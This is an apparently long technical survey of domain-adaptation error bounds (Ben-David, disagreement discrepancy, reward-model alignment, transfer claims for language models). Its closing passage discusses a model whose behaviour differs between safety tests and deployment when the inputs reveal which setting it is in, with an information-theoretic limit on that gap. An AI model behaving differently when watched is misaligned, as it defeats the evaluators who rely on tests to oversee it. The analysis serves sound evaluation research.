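With three features available, pre-training keeps the three patterns that most often survive these alterations. One is the same for every image, so it is useless. The other two are the class, which survives 80% of the time, and the domain, which survives 75% of the time. Pre-training drops the fourth pattern, which groups the clock sketch with the butterfly photo and the butterfly sketch with the clock photo. That pattern survives only if both class and domain change or neither does, which happens 65% of the time.

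One feature then encodes the class and another encodes the domain. The two sketches differ only in the class feature, so the classifier that separates them by the widest margin uses only that feature. It also classifies both photos correctly, even though the domain feature perfectly separates photos from sketches.

The mechanism would fail if, for example, both properties changed 20% of the time and only the domain changed 5% of the time. The class would then stay the same 65% of the time and the mixed pattern 80%, so pre-training would drop the class feature, and a classifier trained on the sketches would misclassify both photos.

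Shen and colleagues prove a general version for a random graph that links two images if altering them can turn one into the other. The probability of a link is ρ if the two images share a class and domain, α if only the domain differs, β if only the class differs, and γ if both differ. If ρ is larger than α and β, and both are larger than γ, then the target error of a linear classifier trained on the source falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of images per class and domain. The error of a linear domain classifier on the same features falls at the same rate. With enough images, the domains therefore become perfectly separable, and the classifier trained on the source still transfers to the target.

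Estimates of these probabilities on DomainNet and Living-17 met the conditions. On the 12 DomainNet pairs, a formula based on the ratios α/γ and β/γ explained 78% of the variation in accuracy, after an adjustment for the difficulty of each target. A test on Living-17 is more convincing, because the formula was fitted to those 12 pairs rather than used to predict new data. Shen and colleagues pre-trained only on images whose domain was easy to recognise, which removed the images most likely to link the domains. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than after pre-training on random subsets of the same size.

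### Why these results do not refute the bound

The Ben-David bound is an upper limit, so a large value does not imply a high target error. In the example with clocks and butterflies, the classifier's source error is 0. The joint error λ is also 0, because the same classifier is right in both domains. The discrepancy term is 1 for linear classifiers. One linear classifier can call every photo a clock and every sketch a butterfly, while another calls everything a butterfly, so the two disagree on every photo and no sketch. The bound is therefore 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, although the actual target error is 0.

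As in the cut-off example, the bound is loose because it covers every classifier in the class. In this example, some of them label both sketches correctly but label both photos as clocks. Training avoids these classifiers because it favors a wide margin, which the bound does not take into account.

The DomainNet experiment also compares two sets of features that separate the domains, since even DANN's were far from aligned. If the domain classifiers belong to HΔH, their errors of 8% and 14% imply discrepancies of about 0.84 and 0.72 within a class. On Living-17, however, the domain was easier to identify from the pre-trained features than from DANN's, and the pre-trained features still transferred better, as the autoencoder features did on Amazon reviews.

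### Where alignment helped

DANN beat ERM by about 8 points on DomainNet and Living-17 and by 5 on Entity-30 when both used the same image alterations. On DomainNet, it was the best method that used only data from the two domains. These results agree with its success on the photos-to-sketches task that Sagawa and colleagues used as a check, and with the gains on digits and synthetic images in earlier experiments.

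In most of these cases, the source and target contain the same classes in similar proportions and differ mainly in visual style. The network also trains on unlabelled images from the target itself. Under these conditions, matching the domains is less likely to pair a source class with a different target class. Lalou and colleagues also suggest that alignment suits images because networks can separate an image's content from its style. But these features do not guarantee success, since DANN failed on the tumour images even with unlabelled data from the target hospital. The image alterations, which included colour changes that imitated differences in how hospitals stain tissue, had already raised ERM's accuracy there from 70.8% to 82.0%.

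Simple alignment was more reliable across different kinds of data. Lalou and colleagues tested a linear version of optimal transport, which rescales and shifts fixed features, many of them from pre-trained networks. It did at least as well as no adaptation on all eight real datasets and had the best average rank of the 20 or so methods that don't train a neural network. Its gains ranged from zero on Amazon reviews to 23 points on newsgroup posts.

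### Larger pre-trained models and fewer target labels

Developers now often start from a model pre-trained on a large general collection and adapt it with a few labelled target examples. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, conclude that existing adaptation theory is insufficient to analyse the error of such models. They object specifically to bounds that use density ratios or related measures of similarity. These bounds often assume that the ratio is known, and they can become infinite when the source does not cover the target. The discrepancy term in the Ben-David bound is always finite, but it can reach 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

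They also object to theories of pre-training that bound the target error by m^(−a) + n^(−b), where m is the number of pre-training examples and n the number of labelled target examples. In such a bound, more pre-training reduces only the first term, but in experiments larger pre-trained models also need fewer target examples.

Fukuchi and colleagues split a pre-trained model into a feature extractor g_e and a head g_h, and insert a small trainable function g_a, called an adapter, between them. They call the target function f* "caulkable" if some adapter in a given class makes g_h(g_a(g_e(x))) a close approximation to f*(x). The learner keeps the pre-trained parts fixed and fits the adapter to the target labels. Their theorem limits the expected squared error, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, to

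n^(−2αβ/(2αβ + 1))

Here α, which is at most 1, measures the smoothness of the head, and β measures how easily simple functions approximate the adapters, so a larger β means an adapter that is easier to learn. If more pre-training increases β, the error falls faster as the number of target labels, n, grows. With α = 1, raising β from 0.5 to 2 changes the rate from n^(−0.5) to n^(−0.8). Ignoring the other factors, the number of labels needed for an error of 0.01 drops from 10,000 to about 320. For classification, the bound is on how far the error exceeds the lowest possible error, and its exponent is half as large.

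The theorem contains neither a distance between domains nor λ, but it requires labelled target data and assumes that a suitable adapter exists. This assumption serves much the same purpose as assuming a small λ. The theorem does not prove that pre-training makes adapters simpler. Fukuchi and colleagues assume this in their result about growing models, and they leave open how to design a pre-training method that ensures it.

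Their experiments offer limited support. On Office-Home, a network with 68 million parameters did best with a one-layer adapter, while one with 26 million needed a deeper adapter. They report a similar pattern from connecting image encoders of two sizes to a language model. Each experiment compares only two models, which differ in the number of parameters, whereas m in the theorem is the amount of pre-training data.

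## Bounding the error of one trained network from unlabelled target data

The discrepancy term in the Ben-David bound covers every pair of hypotheses in a class, but a developer deploying a classifier needs a bound on the error of one trained network. Zhang and colleagues had already fixed one of the two hypotheses, but they used the result to train features, and their bound still contained λ. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) takes the network as given and replaces λ with an assumption about that network. On most of the image data they tried, the resulting bound is below 1 and the true error does not exceed it.

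### From an identity to a bound

Let h be the trained network and f the true labelling rule, which Rosenfeld and Garg take to be the same in both domains. For any other classifier h′, the disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)

This is how often the two classifiers disagree on target inputs minus how often they disagree on source inputs, and it can be negative. If h′ is the true rule f, the disagreements are the network's errors, and

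ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, f)

This identity is exact, but a developer without target labels cannot compute Δ(h, f). Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic h′ to agree with the network on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. Training the critic requires only the network's own predictions. They then assume that

Δ(h, f) ≤ Δ(h, h′)

and it follows that ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + Δ(h, h′). A developer can estimate both terms on the right from labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

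Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the bound and the assumption are equivalent up to sampling error, since subtracting ε_S(h) from both sides of the bound gives the assumption back. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because unlabelled data alone cannot limit the target error. They defend this one by arguing that the critic is trained to make the network look as bad as possible, whereas the true labels were not chosen for that purpose. Even a simple critic may therefore have a larger discrepancy than a complicated true rule. They also cite evidence that linear classifiers on the features of existing networks can remain accurate under large shifts, which suggests that something close to the true rule is often among the possible critics.

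The bound can be much tighter when it applies to a single fixed network. In the example with clocks and butterflies, the Ben-David bound was 1 for a classifier that makes no mistakes. A linear critic that agrees with this classifier on both sketches can disagree with it on at most one of the two photos. No linear critic has a discrepancy above 0.5, so the new bound is 0.5.

The assumption fails if the labels change and the inputs do not. In the earlier spam example of conditional shift, every critic has a discrepancy of 0, so the bound equals the source error of 0.28, but the filter's target error is 0.56. Requiring one labelling rule for both domains excludes this case, but the developer cannot check that requirement without target labels.

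### Training the critic and allowing for sampling error

The critics in the experiments are linear classifiers. Their input is either the network's last layer of features or its logits, the scores that the network gives to the classes. On source inputs, the critic minimises cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, with the network's predictions as the labels. On target inputs, it minimises a disagreement loss that is proportional to

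log(1 + e^(s_y − s̄))

where y is the class that the network predicts, s_y is the critic's score for that class, and s̄ is the average of its scores for the other classes. Rosenfeld and Garg train critics from several starting points and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

With n_S source examples and n_T target examples that played no part in training the network or the critic, their theorem states that, under the assumption and with probability at least 1 − δ,

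ε_T(h) ≤ ε̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T))

where the hats mark values measured on the samples. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to a sum over the examples. The 4 appears because a source example can raise or lower the sum, while a target example can only raise it.

For 10,000 examples from each domain and 99% confidence, the last term is √(50,000 × 4.605 / 200,000,000), or about 0.034. It does not depend on the size of the critic's class, because the theorem concerns one network and one critic instead of all possible pairs. With 5,500 examples from each domain and 95% confidence, the term is 0.037, whereas the classic allowance for the linear classifiers on Amazon reviews was 9.3. Small target samples are still a problem, because some of the test sets contained only 68 images, which makes the term at least 0.18 at 99% confidence.

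### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, including Office-Home, VisDA, DomainNet and the tumour images from different hospitals. They trained networks with ERM, DANN, CDAN, FixMatch (which adapts by self-training) and BN-adapt (which recomputes a network's normalisation statistics on target data).

They compared the bound with methods that predict a network's accuracy from unlabelled data. The simplest, average confidence, estimates accuracy as the mean of the network's highest class probability on target inputs. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) chooses a threshold so that the share of source examples with confidence below it equals the source error, then predicts that the target error is the share of target inputs with confidence below it. Confidence optimal transport (COT) measures how far the predicted probabilities on the target are from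 the distribution of source labels.

In the table, a prediction "holds" if the true error is no higher than the predicted error. The distances are in percentage points. Both the distances and the middle column exclude DANN and CDAN.

| Method | Average distance from true error | How often it held | How often it held for DANN and CDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 2% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 18% |
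| COT | 6.9 | 26% | 18% |
| Bound, critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Bound, critic on logits | 15.0 | 99% | 75% |
| Same, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76% | 42% |

The three accuracy predictors overestimated accuracy in at least 70% of cases, compared with about half for an unbiased predictor, and their overestimates grew as the true error rose. The bound with a critic on logits was more than twice as far from the true error as ATC's estimate, but it almost never understated the error and stayed below 1 even where accuracy had dropped by as much as 70%.

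The comparison is somewhat unfair to the predictors, since they were not designed as upper limits. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore also added a safety margin to each predictor, chosen on all datasets but one and tested on the remaining one. With a margin meant to make the predictions hold in 95% of cases, ATC and COT both held in 94.4%, at average distances of 15.0 and 14.0 points. That is as tight as the bound or slightly tighter, although the paper's main text says that the adjusted predictors are less accurate than the bound. When ATC and COT failed, however, they understated the error by 8.8 and 6.5 points on average, compared with 0.1 for the bound.

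The choice between features and logits as the critic's input affects how much the bound assumes. A critic with more inputs can reach a larger discrepancy, which makes the assumption safer but the bound looser. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried critics that used only the main directions of variation in the features. As they removed directions, the bound fell and eventually became invalid for many shifts.

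They found a warning sign of this that needs no target labels. With enough features, the critic's agreement with the network on source data rises quickly to its maximum, and with too few it rises slowly and unevenly. Their score divides the highest agreement by the sum of the starting agreement and the size of every rise and fall on the way to that maximum. If agreement starts at 0.6, rises to 0.8, falls to 0.7 and then rises to 0.9, the score is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. A rise with no falls scores 1. The score correlates roughly with how far the bound is above the true error, but it does not guarantee that the bound is valid.

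Anyone with target labels can test the assumption afterwards. If the measured target error is far enough below the bound, the assumption must have held for that network and shift, except with a small probability. Rosenfeld and Garg set this probability at one in a million and left out DANN, CDAN and target samples of fewer than 500 images. The test confirmed the assumption in 55.7% of the remaining cases for critics on features and in 25.7% for critics on logits. In the other cases it neither confirmed nor refuted the assumption. The assumption therefore has better support than that of a small λ, but a developer must still assume that a new target resembles these datasets.

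### Networks trained to align the domains

The bound with a critic on logits held for only 75% of the networks trained with DANN or CDAN. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected failures here. Any critic can serve as a domain classifier that guesses "target" where the critic disagrees with the network and "source" where it agrees. Its balanced accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the critic's discrepancy. If training produces features on which no such classifier exceeds 60% balanced accuracy, no critic can have a discrepancy above 0.2, however high the target error is.

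In the extreme case, where the map sends two intervals onto one, every critic that uses the map's features has a discrepancy of 0. The bound for the cut-off at 1/2 is therefore 0, although the target error is 1. If a network was trained to make source and target features hard to tell apart, a low bound is weak evidence of low target error, because the training has suppressed the differences that a critic measures.

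When the bound failed for these networks in the experiments, it understated the error by 5.3 points on average, compared with about 10 points for ATC and COT. Critics on the full features gave a valid bound in every case.

### Discounting regions that both domains share

Mishra and Liu (2025) argue in *ODD* that the critics are often more pessimistic than necessary. Suppose a group of similar images makes up 30% of both domains. A critic that disagrees with the network on all of them adds 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 to the discrepancy, the same as one that agrees on all of them. During training, however, the source loss favours agreement on these images and the target loss favours disagreement. Mishra and Liu found that this conflict leads to critics that agree with the network less than they could.

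Their overlap-aware method changes the critic's training in three steps:

1. Train a domain classifier on the features or logits of source and target inputs.
2. For each target input x, compute the probability s(x) that it came from the target.
3. Multiply the disagreement loss on x by s(x), so that inputs typical of the source count less.

The method also assumes that the network's errors in the region of overlap contribute no more to the target error than to the source error. Mishra and Liu justify this by arguing that the network has seen plenty of labelled data there. The new bound is no tighter for a given critic, so any improvement comes from training a less pessimistic critic.

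They also derive a version for domains with different labelling rules. It is the bound of Zhang and colleagues, with λ as an extra term, plus the sampling allowance. To obtain a number, they set λ to 0, arguing that both domains usually share a labelling rule. Setting λ to 0 also requires the hypothesis class to contain that rule. Rosenfeld and Garg's assumption does not require this, because it compares only discrepancies.

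Mishra and Liu repeated the earlier experiments on ten of the image datasets. The table shows the results at 99% confidence for networks trained without DANN or CDAN.

| Critic and method | Average distance from true error | How often the bound held |
|---|---|---|
| Features, original | 28.4 | 100% |
| Features, overlap-aware | 25.4 | 98.9% |
| Logits, original | 15.3 | 98.9% |
| Logits, overlap-aware | 11.9 | 93.4% |

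With critics on logits, the overlap-aware bound is 3.4 points closer to the true error, but it fails in 6.6% of cases when it should fail in at most 1%. The failures are small, averaging 2.9 points. Mishra and Liu suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap. A weak domain classifier would do this by assigning typical target inputs to the source, and the method would then discount disagreements that should count.

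They also tried the method on text, using online comments labelled as toxic or not. The target was comments labelled as mentioning Black people, and the source was other comments. A linear classifier on features from the language model BERT was about 75% accurate on the source and 65% on the target. The original method guaranteed a target accuracy of about 58%, and the overlap-aware method about 63%. Both guarantees held, but the test covered only one pair of domains.

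### Losses that leave the critic too weak

Six months later, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite fault in the same critics. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* shows that the loss used by Rosenfeld and Garg can produce a critic that disagrees with the network too little. With more than two classes, the loss is not statistically consistent: a critic can minimise it perfectly without having the largest possible discrepancy, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic.

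An example with ten classes shows why. Group A makes up 40% of the source images and 50% of the target images, and group B makes up the rest. The network is wrong on every image in A and right on every image in B, so its source error is 0.4 and its target error is 0.5. The best critic disagrees with the network only on group A, so the critic's discrepancy is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Adding this to the source error gives a bound of 0.5, which equals the target error.

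Training does not find this critic. Suppose it starts by giving all ten classes the same score on group A:

- **Source loss:** raising the score of the network's class reduces the cross-entropy at a rate of 0.9, because the critic gives that class a probability of only 0.1. Group A is 40% of the source, so the weighted rate is 0.36.
- **Target loss:** raising the same score increases the disagreement loss at a rate of 0.5. Group A is 50% of the target, so the weighted rate is 0.25.

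Since 0.36 is more than 0.25, training raises the score and the critic agrees with the network. It also agrees on group B, so its discrepancy is 0 and the bound is 0.4, below the true error of 0.5. In general, with K classes, the trained critic disagrees only where the source density is less than K/(2K − 2) of the target density. This fraction should be 1, and it is for two classes, but for ten classes it is 5/9. With the loss Ginsberg and colleagues proposed in 2023 for detecting harmful shifts, the fraction is 1/(K − 1), or 1/9 for ten classes.

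Marchant and colleagues propose a different disagreement loss,

−log(1 − σ_y)

where σ_y is the probability that the critic gives to the network's class. They state that it is consistent for any number of classes, but their proof has a gap. It assumes that the critic's top class has a probability above one half, which is true for two classes but not for more. In the example, the new total loss on group A is lowest when σ_y is 4/9, however the critic divides the other 5/9. If it gives all of this to one class, it disagrees with the network, as it should. If it divides it equally among the nine other classes, each gets about 0.06 and the critic still agrees with the network. The new loss therefore allows the best critic but does not ensure it, and the case for using it rests on experiments.

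Marchant and colleagues reran Rosenfeld and Garg's code on 130 combinations of shift and network, and the new loss gave a larger discrepancy than the old one in almost 80% of them. For networks trained with DANN or CDAN, the new loss reduced the number of invalid bounds from 13 to 6. At high confidence levels, both losses still produced more invalid bounds than the theorem allows.

The larger discrepancies also make the bound looser. In another experiment, Marchant and colleagues trained new networks with ERM and listed the bounds for 17 source-target pairs. The results below count the entries for unaltered target data.

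| Loss used to train the critic | Bounds below the true error | Bounds equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ginsberg and colleagues | 5 | 0 |
| Rosenfeld and Garg | 0 | 3 |
| Marchant and colleagues | 1 | 7 |

Each entry comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. But the new loss gave a vacuous bound on every pair from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where the true errors were 30% to 36%. The older loss was the better compromise on these unaltered images.

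### What a weak critic does to the guarantee

An under-trained critic finds too small a discrepancy, so the bound comes out lower and seems tighter, but the true error may exceed it. Poor optimisation therefore makes the result look better here, although it usually makes results look worse. The five invalid bounds in the table illustrate this, as they come from the loss whose critics disagreed least with the networks. A developer who measures a small discrepancy cannot tell directly whether the shift is harmless or the critic is weak. A weak domain classifier causes the same problem for the Ben-David bound.

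The remedy is to search harder for a critic with a larger discrepancy, which can only make the assumption safer. In the later experiments, Marchant and colleagues trained 30 critics for each bound and kept the best one. Rosenfeld and Garg suggest training critics with more than one disagreement loss, then choosing between them on one part of the held-out data and computing the bound on the other. These steps don't prove that the search has found the largest discrepancy, or that the largest discrepancy in the critic's class exceeds that of the true labels.

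Marchant and colleagues also tested the bound on target data chosen to defeat it. They altered up to half of the target images, changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range, so that the network made more mistakes while the critic continued to agree with it. Of the three losses, the new one found the largest discrepancy in 87.5% of cases without an attack and in all cases when half of the images were altered. The bound still became less reliable. On a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the attack raised the network's error from 9.3% to 35.7%, while the bound stayed at about 28.5%. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that nobody chose the target to make the network fail. This argument does not apply to an attacker, so the bound offers little protection in security applications.

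Critics can also detect a harmful shift without bounding the error. Marchant and colleagues tested whether a critic could do this with only ten target patients, using medical records with five levels of heart disease. The probability that the test scored a shifted sample higher than an unshifted one was 0.91 with the new loss and 0.82 with the loss of Ginsberg and colleagues. With 50 patients, both probabilities were above 0.99.

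### Related bounds from 2026

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) instead trains a second classifier to agree with the network as much as possible. The second classifier is of a type with a tight theoretical bound on its error, for instance because it compresses well. The network's error is at most the second classifier's error plus the rate at which the two disagree, which can be estimated from unlabelled data. This needs no assumption like Rosenfeld and Garg's, but it works because both classifiers are evaluated on a distribution for which there are labels. Under a shift, the second classifier's target error would be as unknown as the network's.

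*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), from November, returns to the choice of classifier. It proposes training h so that, for every candidate g in a class, the disagreement between h and g on the target is at most the source error of g plus a small amount η. In effect, each critic must match the source labels instead of the network's predictions. Applying this condition to the ideal joint hypothesis h*, and then the triangle inequality, gives

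ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h*) + η = λ + η

The source error of h no longer appears as a separate term. The developer can estimate η from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, but λ still depends on target labels.

The two-feature spam example shows how η can reveal a problem. Both filters are always right on the source, but they disagree on every target message. Any classifier therefore disagrees with at least one of them on at least half of the target messages, so η is at least 0.5. A filter that flags everything has an η of 0.5 and a target error of 0.5. The two original filters both have an η of 1, because nothing in the available data distinguishes them. Yet the filter that flags strangers is wrong on every target message, while the filter that flags requests for money is always right.

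## How the bound is used in arguments about language models

Developers of language models often train on tasks with plentiful, easily checked answers and hope the models will also improve on other tasks. Several groups have used the Ben-David bound or a similar inequality to justify this hope. The bound concerns classifiers, so each argument depends on what the researchers count as the source, the target and the hypothesis, and on which terms of the bound they measured.

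### Geometry problems and spatial reasoning

In *Euclid's Gift*, Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 29,695 geometry problems. They hoped to improve the models' spatial reasoning, such as judging which of two objects in a photo is closer to the camera. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and is trained to favor the attempts that reach the right answer.

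In their argument, the source is geometry problems and the target is spatial tasks in general. The hypothesis h records whether a model's answer is correct: h(x) is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it does not. The error of h is therefore the share of questions that the model gets wrong, and two hypotheses disagree on a question when one model is right and the other is wrong. Lian and colleagues then write the bound as

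ε_T(h) ≲ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T)

They drop λ because they expect continued progress to produce a model that is nearly perfect at both geometry and spatial tasks. If H contains such a model, λ is close to zero. They do not measure the discrepancy term, because no dataset represents the full range of spatial tasks. They argue the term is plausibly smaller for geometry than for a narrow skill such as counting objects, since geometry covers many of the regularities that spatial tasks depend on.

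The assumption that removes λ makes it hard to keep the discrepancy term small. H must contain a perfect model, h*. Suppose it also contains a model that solves every geometry problem and fails every spatial task, which could simply be h* with an added rule to refuse all questions outside geometry. This model and h* agree on the whole source and disagree on the whole target, so the discrepancy term is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

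Less extreme models cause the same problem. Since h* is always right, it disagrees with another model exactly where that model is wrong, so

½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) ≥ |ε_T(h) − ε_S(h)| for every h in H

If some model in H has an error rate of 20% on geometry problems and 50% on spatial tasks, the discrepancy term is at least 0.3. A small discrepancy term would therefore mean that every model in H does about as well on spatial tasks as on geometry, which is what the argument was supposed to show. One could restrict H to the models that training produces, but finding out how those models perform takes an experiment.

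The evidence for transfer comes from that experiment, which Lian and colleagues ran. The table gives average scores for seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on geometry |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench: videos of indoor scenes | 36.6 | 41.8 |
| MindCube: scenes from changing viewpoints | 31.4 | 38.1 |
| Super-CLEVR: computer-generated scenes | 59.6 | 71.4 |
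| Omni3D-Bench: distances and sizes in images | 28.9 | 31.9 |

All seven models improved on all four benchmarks, though by very different amounts. On MindCube the gains ranged from 0.5 to 18.5 points, and the smallest model accounted for 40% of the total.

Some of the improvement could come from reinforcement learning itself, whatever the problems are about. As a control, Lian and colleagues trained models the same way on an equal number of questions from Clevr-CoGenT, a dataset about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Across the eight models for which they report this comparison, the average VSI-Bench score was 35.4 before training, 38.9 after the control and 41.0 after training on geometry problems. The control therefore produced more than 60% of the gain that geometry training did. Every model still scored higher after geometry training than after the control, by 0.5 to 4.3 points,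 but each result comes from a single random seed, so the smallest differences may be noise.

Clevr-CoGenT also requires spatial reasoning, so the control shows that training on geometry worked better than training on another spatial dataset, but not that knowledge of geometry caused the difference. Training on algebra problems would help to separate the effect of geometry knowledge from that of general practice at multi-step reasoning.

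Geometry training did not improve every score. Lian and colleagues also trained one of the models to imitate worked solutions from a different geometry dataset. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 40.0 to 43.7, but its MindCube score fell from 39.8 to 38.3. They also applied their original method to a model already trained by other researchers on 4.1 million spatial examples. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 44.3 to 55.5, while its MindCube score fell from 35.5 to 34.8. They suggest that plane geometry teaches little about changes of viewpoint, and that training on it mainly strengthens concepts a model already has. The bound does not capture this explanation, because the discrepancy term and λ depend on the two domains and the hypothesis class, not on what a particular model learned earlier.

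### Reward models for domains without human ratings

Developers use reward models to train language models on human preferences. Given a prompt x and a response y, a reward model r outputs a score r(x, y). It learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Such pairs are common in English but scarce in many other languages.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose a method called DIAL for this situation. It uses labelled pairs from the source and unlabelled prompts and responses from the target. The design follows DANN, with a language model computing the features and a reward head, which scores responses, in place of the label head. The features and the reward head are trained to minimise

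−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + c·W

averaged over the source pairs. Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and c is a weight. W is the domain head's estimate of the Wasserstein distance between the source and target features, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A domain classifier's error is zero whenever the domains are fully separate, but the Wasserstein distance still measures how far apart they are.

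Wu and Choudhury justify the objective with a theorem in which the hypothesis is the reward model. Its error is the average of σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)), a smooth version of the probability that it ranks a pair incorrectly. If r changes by at most K times the distance between two inputs, the theorem states that

ε_T(r) ≤ ε_S(r) + (K/2)·W₁(D_S, D_T)

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the source and target distributions of prompts and responses. There is no λ. Wu and Choudhury assume that one true reward function determines preferences in both domains, but this assumption is not enough to make the theorem true.

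Suppose there is one prompt and a single number describes each response. In the source, people compare responses 0 and 1 and prefer 1. In the target, they compare 0.01 and 1.01 and prefer 0.01. One reward function can produce both preferences because the four responses are all different. The reward model r(y) = 4y has a source error of σ(−4), or 0.018, and a target error of σ(4), or 0.982. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01 and K is 4, so the theorem would limit the target error to 0.018 + 0.02 = 0.038.

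The proof mistakenly compares the distributions of individual responses, which contain no information about which response in each pair people preferred. As with the odd and even points, preferences can reverse between neighbouring inputs. A correct bound needs a further assumption about the true reward function or a term that depends on target preferences, as λ does.

The case for DIAL therefore also depends on its experiments, which used a language model with about 2 billion parameters. The first three rows of the table give the share of pairs ranked correctly, and the last row gives the rank correlation with human scores.

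| Source and target | Source preferences only | DIAL | Target preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Formal to informal Reddit posts | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Parts of student essays to whole essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL did as well across languages as training on target preferences. On the essays it closed only about a seventh of the gap, and a method that used no target data did slightly better on this measure.

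The experiments across languages and writing styles avoid the problem of unequal class proportions because each pair contains one preferred and one rejected response, so about half of the responses in both domains are preferred. A developer's own target data may be less balanced. Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL to update a reward model during reinforcement learning, with the original preference data as the source and the language model's latest responses as the target. As the language model improves, a growing share of its responses should be good. But a reward head using perfectly aligned features gives both sets of responses the same distribution of scores, so its scores cannot reflect an overall improvement. DIAL still sped up training and led to better results on 227 prompts that the language model should either answer or refuse, possibly because training depends more on how the reward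 model ranks responses than on their average score.

The same two experiments also hold people's preferences fixed. The Korean, Thai and Chinese examples are machine translations of English Reddit posts and keep the original users' preferences, and the formal posts are rewritten versions of the informal ones. These tests therefore cannot show whether Korean readers would prefer different answers. They might on the legal advice forum that supplied some of the data, since laws differ between countries. Preferences could differ more in the essay experiment, because the source labels are ratings of parts of an argument and the target labels are ratings of whole essays. That experiment also has the largest remaining gap, but the source and target texts differ greatly in length too, so the cause is unclear.

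Wu and Choudhury describe how alignment could fail when the task is to pick the odd one out. Each source list contains fruits and one vegetable, and each target list contains vegetables and one fruit. A reward model could match the fruits in one domain with the vegetables in the other and learn to choose whatever is not a fruit. It would always be right on the source and always wrong on the target, like the classifier in the example of two intervals mapped onto one.

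They recommend more varied target data to prevent this. In their test, the odd item could come from any of four other food categories. Across 20 pairs of categories, DIAL raised average target accuracy from 32% to 56%, compared with 20% for guessing.

### Training trajectories as a measure of distance

In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a model's progress during training to judge whether unlabelled problems resemble labelled ones. They train a language model on mathematics problems, only some of which come with answers. For each problem without an answer, the model produces several solutions, and its most common answer serves as the label. After each pass through the data, the method records how often the model gives the correct answer to each labelled problem and the most common answer to each unlabelled one. It trains on an unlabelled problem only if that problem's sequence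 of rates is similar to the average sequence for labelled problems.

Their theorem, in its informal version, limits the model's error on the true distribution of problems to

R_l + λ′ + α·E[1 − TCS] + L_y·(1 − C + √(ln(2n/δ)/(2G)))

The terms are as follows:

- **R_l** is the error on the labelled problems.
- **λ′** limits the effect of the shift between labelled and unlabelled problems.
- **TCS** is the cosine similarity between a problem's trajectory and the labelled average, and α is its weight.
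- **L_y** is the largest possible difference between two labels.
- **C** is the average share of the model's G answers that agree with the most common one, over n problems.

The similarity term replaces the discrepancy between domains, but similar trajectories do not show that the model is learning correct answers. Suppose the model answers labelled problems correctly 40%, 60% and then 80% of the time, and gives the same wrong answer to an unlabelled problem at those rates. The similarity is 1, so that term is 0, and C keeps rising as the model becomes more consistent. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so rates of 20%, 30% and 40% would match the labelled average perfectly. The bound holds in such cases only if λ′ covers the error, and λ′ depends on the correct answers to the unlabelled problems. The allowance for a finite number of answers can also be large. With 8 answers to each of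 3,000 problems and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.86.

The method worked well as a way to select data. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems, and it averaged 42.6% on six mathematics benchmarks. Training on the labelled problems alone gave 39.4%, and the best method that used the unlabelled problems without selecting among them gave 40.0%. Training with answers to all 4,000 problems gave 43.1%.

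Another experiment used a larger shift, with 1,000 labelled mathematics problems and 1,000 unlabelled problems from other subjects. Average accuracy on three benchmarks outside mathematics was 56.9%, compared with 57.8% when all 2,000 problems had labels. These results support the assumption that similar trajectories are informative for this model and data, but they do not give a value for λ′.

### Testing and deployment

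Safety evaluations involve a different kind of transfer. Developers observe how a model behaves in tests and want to know how it will behave in deployment, so the test is the source and deployment is the target. The hypothesis is the model's policy, the rule that maps its inputs to actions. If nothing in the inputs distinguishes the two settings, the model's behaviour cannot differ between them. This follows from the data-processing argument that Zhao and colleagues applied to features.

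Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, puts a number on this. Let R be the setting, test or deployment, each with probability one half. Let Z be what the model observes and A the action it takes. Then

TV(A_test, A_deployment) ≤ √(2·I(Z; R))

where TV is again the total variation, from 0 to 1. I(Z; R) is the information that Z gives about R, measured in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each.

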